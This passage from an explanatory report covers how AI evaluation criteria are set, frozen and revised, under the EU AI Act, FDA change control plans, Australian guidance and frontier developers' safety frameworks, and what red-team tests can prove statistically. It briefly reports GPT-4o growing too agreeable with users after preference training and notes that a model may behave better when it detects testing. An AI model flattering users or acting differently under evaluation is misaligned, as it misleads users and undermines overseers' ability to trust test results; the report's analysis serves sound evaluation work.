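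A serious problem may still turn up during the final test. Suppose the graders find a letter that reveals another patient's diagnosis, and nobody had written a criterion about privacy. The hospital shouldn't release the tool just because it met the frozen criteria. A sensible rule is that a new criterion can block a release but can't turn a failure into a pass until the team has tested the tool against it on more new data. This rule isn't perfectly fair, because a buyer who dislikes a supplier could look for a new reason to say no. Requiring the buyer to apply the same criterion to every supplier would make that harder.

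A team that freezes its criteria also has to allow for updates to the system. Shankar and colleagues warn that a new model or a change to its instructions can cause criteria drift again. But if the team revises its rubric for every version, it can't tell whether a higher score reflects a better system or an easier test. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* suggests keeping broad criteria such as accuracy and safety stable, while letting detailed checklist items change as models improve. The team could also grade both the old and new versions of the system with the same rubric before retiring that rubric.

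### What a pilot cannot show

A pilot is useful for finding common faults. If a fault occurs independently in each output with probability *f*, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* outputs is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

| How often the fault occurs | Chance of seeing it in 20 outputs | In 100 outputs | In 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 88% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 18% | 63% | over 99.9% |
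| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 10% | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 1% | 10% |

One participant in Shankar's study thought that everyone should have to review at least 20 outputs before choosing criteria. That would be enough to find most of the faults that users meet every day. But a fault that occurs once in 10,000 outputs probably wouldn't appear even in a pilot of 1,000, and if the tool wrote a million letters, about 100 of them would have that fault. These figures are also optimistic, because graders don't always recognise a fault when they see one.

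Some harms aren't contained in any single output, and a larger pilot wouldn't help with those. Suppose an AI tool writes good covering letters for job applicants. A grader who reads them one at a time may give every letter full marks. But if most applicants use the tool, employers may receive hundreds of similar letters and find it harder to tell who is suited to the job. That harm may not appear until the tool is popular.

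Other harms appear only as people or systems change over time. Endoscopists may lose skill after months of working with AI, and nobody could detect that loss by grading the software's output on its first day. Zhang and colleagues point to GPT-4o, which learned to agree with users too readily after OpenAI trained it on feedback that reflected their preferences at one point in time. A single agreeable reply may look helpful, and the problem becomes clearer when the model also agrees with people who are wrong.

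The team can still decide in advance to look for slow or widespread effects, and can record how people perform before the system is introduced. But it can't finalize a complete list of those effects after a pilot of a few weeks, because some of them won't have happened yet.

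## What do laws and developers' own rules require to be fixed in advance?

Teams that pilot their criteria and then freeze them usually do so voluntarily. The EU's AI Act will legally require part of this practice for *high-risk* systems. These include software that scores exams, sorts job applications, rates borrowers or assists in surgery, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*.

### Fixed thresholds in a repeating process

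The Act's risk management rules, set out in the European Commission's *Article 9*, contain two requirements that seem to conflict. Under paragraph 8, a provider (the company that develops a system and puts it on the market) must test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. The provider can test at any stage of development but must do so before release. Paragraph 2 describes risk management as a "continuous iterative process" throughout the system's life, with regular review and updating.

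A provider can meet both demands if it revises its criteria only between rounds of testing. Suppose a provider requires 90% recall from a mole checker, measures 94% and releases it. Hospital records later show recall of only 80% among people with dark skin. Paragraph 2 requires the provider to evaluate risks that come to light after release, so it might add a minimum of 90% for that group. The next version would have to meet the new minimum, but the first version would still have passed under the criteria that applied when it was tested.

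The Act doesn't define "probabilistic threshold". A natural reading is a limit on how often something may happen, such as missing no more than 10% of melanomas. Paragraph 8 also doesn't specify how long before a test the provider must set the threshold. A provider whose system fell short of a 90% detection threshold could lower the threshold to 85% and test again, as long as it could still judge the remaining risk acceptable, as paragraph 5 requires.

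The provider would still have to leave a record. Under the European Commission's *Annex IV*, its technical documentation must include test logs, and test reports that the people responsible have signed and dated. The provider also has to explain why its metrics are appropriate, what the system is designed to optimise, which trade-offs it made, and how accurate the system is for particular groups. An inspector could use these records to ask why the provider lowered a threshold between two tests. But the Annex requires dates on the test reports, not on the thresholds, and the documentation is for the authorities, not the public.

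### How accurate is "appropriate"?

*Article 15* of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" but doesn't give a figure. Providers must declare the level and the metrics in the instructions for use. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that "accuracy" here means how well a system performs its task, not the share of answers it gets right. EU product laws usually state an aim and leave the technical details to standards, so that the laws don't become outdated as technology changes.

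Schnurr (2025), in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act*, proposes as a general minimum that a system should be at least as accurate as the average person doing the same task, or as the usual non-AI technology if that is more accurate than people. Other AI systems would also serve as benchmarks once their accuracy was established and no longer exceptional. A provider could still sell a less accurate system if it proved that the benefits to society outweighed the risks.

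This would give providers a definite target, but it doesn't settle which measure of accuracy to compare. If the average dermatologist had 88% recall and 90% specificity, Tool A from earlier, with 95% recall and 80% specificity, would pass on recall but fail on specificity. Tool B, with 80% recall and 95% specificity, would do the reverse. Schnurr suggests that standards for each field should specify the metrics.

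Those standards are late. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a provider that follows a *harmonised standard* can be presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act, but only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal. The first standard written for the Act, on quality management, came out in July 2026, according to *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) from CEN-CENELEC, the European bodies that write the standards.

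The accuracy standard is still a draft, and its number has changed. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expected accuracy to be in prEN 18229-2, but Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists that draft as "Transparency" in *AI Act and Standardization* (2026). DIN's German listing, *AI trustworthiness framework*, still has the old title, "Accuracy and robustness", but its summary describes transparency. Accuracy now has its own draft, prEN 18229-4, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. That draft is meant for every sector, so it is unlikely to specify the recall a mole checker needs.

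The standards will still affect what providers measure, so it matters who writes them. In November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about how the standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### When do these duties begin?

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as software that sorts job applications, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The regulation gives the late standards as one reason for the delay.

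Parliament approved the changes by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes more cosmetic than real in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and says they mainly provided more time. The delay gives the standards bodies longer to finish, but it won't resolve what "appropriate" means.

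Many systems will be exempt for longer. A system already on the market when the rules start to apply will have to comply only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A company could therefore release a tool in November 2027 and avoid setting thresholds under Article 9 until it significantly changes the design, which gives it a reason to put off improvements.

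### Approving changes before anyone makes them

US law is more specific about updates to medical software. A company that significantly changes a medical device usually needs the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review the device again, which is slow for software that could be retrained every few months. In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with a device, so that the maker could later make the planned changes without a new review.

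The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A maker goes through these steps:

1. **Describe the changes.** The maker lists a limited number of specific changes, all of which must keep the device within its intended use.
2. **Write a protocol.** For each change, it says what data it will use, how it will retrain and test the model, and what results would be good enough. It also says how it will release the update and tell users.
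3. **Assess the impact.** It sets out the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together, compared with a device that has none of them.
4. **Get the plan authorised.** The FDA reviews the plan as part of its review of the device.
5. **Make the change.** The maker follows the protocol. If the new version meets the acceptance criteria, the maker can release it. If it fails and the maker can't resolve the failure, the maker records this and doesn't release that change.

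Here is how a plan might look for a mole checker used by clinic staff. The criteria are invented.

| Change | Allowed under the plan? | What the new version must show |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on new photographs to reduce false alarms | Yes | Higher specificity, and recall no more than 1 percentage point below the authorised version, counting the whole confidence interval |
| Accept photographs from another phone | Yes | Recall and specificity within 2 points of the old phone's, on photographs of the same moles |
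| Let patients use it at home | No | The maker needs a new FDA review, because the users and setting are different |

The maker has to compare each update with the authorised version, not the previous update, so that small losses in performance don't add up. It also has to keep its test data away from the people who retrain the model.

A plan covers only anticipated changes, and a maker that wants to revise the plan generally has to go back to the FDA. The plan's criteria tend to concern how well the device performs, not whether patients end up healthier. The AI Act has a similar rule for systems that keep learning after release. A later change doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider documented it at the first assessment.

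Regulators have done less to set criteria for how a device performs once hospitals are using it. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life, which encouraged makers to plan how to monitor performance. In September 2025 it asked the public which measures to use in practice, how to detect when performance drifts, and what should trigger a response, but imposed no new duties. A maker can therefore have an approved test for its next update but no rule for when the current version has become too inaccurate to keep using.

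### What must a public agency decide?

*Statement 12* ("Define success criteria") of the Australian government's technical standard for AI requires government agencies to choose several complementary metrics, because relying on one could give them false confidence. Agencies must also weigh trade-offs, such as whether it would be worse for a security tool to miss a cyberattack or to flag a legitimate user as a threat. Possible metrics range from error rates and running costs to the wellbeing of staff who use the system.

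Agencies should also reconsider their metrics as the project goes on and check that the metrics record errors correctly, though the wording for these steps is "should" rather than the stronger "must". Despite its title, Statement 12 doesn't call for a pass mark, so an agency could choose sensible metrics, look at the results and only then decide what was good enough.

The UK government's guidance on evaluating the impact of AI interventions supplements the Magenta Book, its evaluation handbook. The guidance focuses more on whether an AI tool caused a change. It encourages departments to explain how they expect a tool to work and to plan the evaluation early, because a fair comparison with people who don't have the tool is hard to arrange after everyone has it. Early planning might have helped the Department for Business and Trade, whose study of Copilot collected too little data on productivity.

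### When is a model too dangerous to release?

Companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models have written their own rules, usually called safety frameworks. A framework sets *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability at which the company must add safeguards before it releases a model. A high score on tests for these abilities means extra work and delay, so the company has a reason to want a low one.

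Anthropic applied such a threshold in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its Responsible Scaling Policy required stricter safeguards for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In one test, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%, according to the model's system card (the safety report published with it).

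Anthropic said it had not established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models, so it added the safeguards as a precaution. The written threshold alone didn't determine this decision, because "significantly help" has no exact value. The decision also depended on how Anthropic handled unclear evidence. If its rule had been to wait for proof, the same results could have led to a release without the extra safeguards.

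In February 2026 Anthropic revised the policy. Earlier versions had committed it to pausing if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. Version 3 dropped the general promise to pause on its own. It kept capability thresholds but separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic said it made these changes because its tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, some of the strictest safeguards were very hard for one company to achieve, and a pause by one developer might leave the lead to less careful ones. Anthropic also promised regular public reports on risk.

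Chris Painter, policy director at the evaluation organisation METR, told *TIME* that moving away from clear thresholds could have a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger grows gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. Anthropic's point about unclear tests is fair, as the Opus 4 case shows, but it is a better reason to improve the tests, or to set a rule for unclear results, than to drop the promise to stop. The argument about competitors is a stronger reason for dropping it, though Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023, when it first made the promise. A company has most reason to revise a commitment to pause when pausing would hurt the company, which is also when the commitment matters most.

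OpenAI had written a similar exception into its framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. In the EU, companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to define levels of risk in advance and say which they consider acceptable. The European Commission can also question companies, and by late November 2026 it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

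### Can a test show that a model is below the threshold?

Developers often check for dangerous behaviour by *red-teaming*, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how strongly a test that finds nothing harmful supports the conclusion that the model is safe.

Suppose we want to know whether a model responds harmfully to 1 in 1,000 prompts of some kind, or to only 1 in 2,000. We try 520 prompts, the size of a widely used test called AdvBench, and see no harmful responses. A model with the higher rate would produce this result 59% of the time, and one with the lower rate 77% of the time. The result is therefore only 1.3 times as likely with the safer model, so it is very weak evidence of which rate is correct.

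In general, if the two possible harm rates are p and p/2, a clean result from n independent prompts multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by:

[(1 − p/2) / (1 − p)]^n

The next table applies this to three pairs of rates. The last column shows how many prompts, all with harmless responses, are needed to multiply the odds by 100. Kaur considers this a suitable standard for a regulator who starts with even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay.

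| Harm rates compared | Effect on the odds of 520 clean results | Prompts needed to multiply the odds by 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 or 1 in 200 | 14 times | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000 | 1.3 times | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 20,000 | 1.03 times | 92,097 |

So a clean result is strong evidence about common harms but almost no evidence about rare ones. At the highest of these rates, it is even more informative than a single failure. A model that gave one harmful response in 520 would still probably have the lower rate, because a model with the higher rate would give about five. For rare harms, a single failure is more informative than a clean result. It can also show that the model is able to do the harmful thing, which no number of clean results can disprove.

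Distinguishing a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 from half that rate takes 9,204 prompts. Distinguishing it from a rate near zero would take about 4,600, but that number would still grow tenfold each time the harm became ten times rarer.

The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest, because test prompts are often variations on a few templates. If 520 prompts came in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they would provide only about as much information as 274 independent prompts. Kaur also found that prompts from two common safety tests looked quite unlike a sample of ordinary users' questions. They may be closer to real attacks, but there is no large public collection of real attacks to check this against. A model may also behave better when it detects that it is being tested.

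Skilled testers can learn much more from each attempt. Suppose a team's attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of safe ones. If one full attempt fails, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold, as much as they would after about 4,400 clean prompts in the 1-in-1,000 case. But if the attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, a failed attempt raises the odds only 1.5 times. Developers can't tell these two teams apart from the usual figure, how often an attack succeeds. They would need to try the attack on models they already know to be safe or unsafe, and Kaur says they rarely report having done so.

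The harm rates in these calculations are assumptions, and nobody knows the true rate for the rarest harms. The mathematics is also old, as Kaur acknowledges, but a developer can do the calculations before testing. If its rule is that a model must respond harmfully to fewer than one in 10,000 prompts, about 30,000 prompts with no harmful responses would bring the chance of wrongly passing a model at that rate below 5%. If the developer could run only 2,000 prompts, it would know before testing that the results couldn't show that the model meets the rule. An EU provider could do the same calculation when choosing a probabilistic threshold under Article 9.

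Kaur therefore wants developers to preregister the harms they will test for, the rates they need to detect and the criteria they will use to decide. When a harm is too rare for any practical test to detect, Kaur recommends that developers say so and rely on other kinds of evidence. Human trials such as the one for Opus 4 may provide such evidence, though Kaur leaves their limits to later work.

### Who sets, changes and checks the criteria?

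| Regime | Who sets the criterion? | Who may change it? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider, within the Act's general requirements | The provider, which must keep records | Usually the provider before release, or an outside body for some systems; national authorities afterwards |
| FDA change control plans | The maker proposes it and the FDA authorises it | Generally the maker with the FDA's agreement | The maker tests each update; the FDA can inspect |
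| Australia's Statement 12 | The agency | The agency | Mainly the agency |
| Frontier safety frameworks | The developer | The developer, which may have to publish its reasons | Mainly the developer, with some outside testers and regulators |

Only the FDA's system has someone independent approve the pass mark before the results come in. This works because the FDA reviews one device with a stated purpose, so it can ask whether a loss of 1 point in recall is acceptable for that purpose. Doing the same for a general-purpose model would be much harder, because it has thousands of uses and risks that nobody has measured.

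The EU's approach covers many more kinds of product, but it relies on providers to choose sensible thresholds and on inspectors to notice when they don't. Its records are more detailed than most developers' public frameworks, but outsiders can't read them. For example, if a provider lowers the minimum recall for a mole checker between two tests, patients may see only the accuracy declared in the instructions. When a frontier developer covered by California's law weakens a threshold, anyone can compare the two published versions of its framework and judge the reason given.
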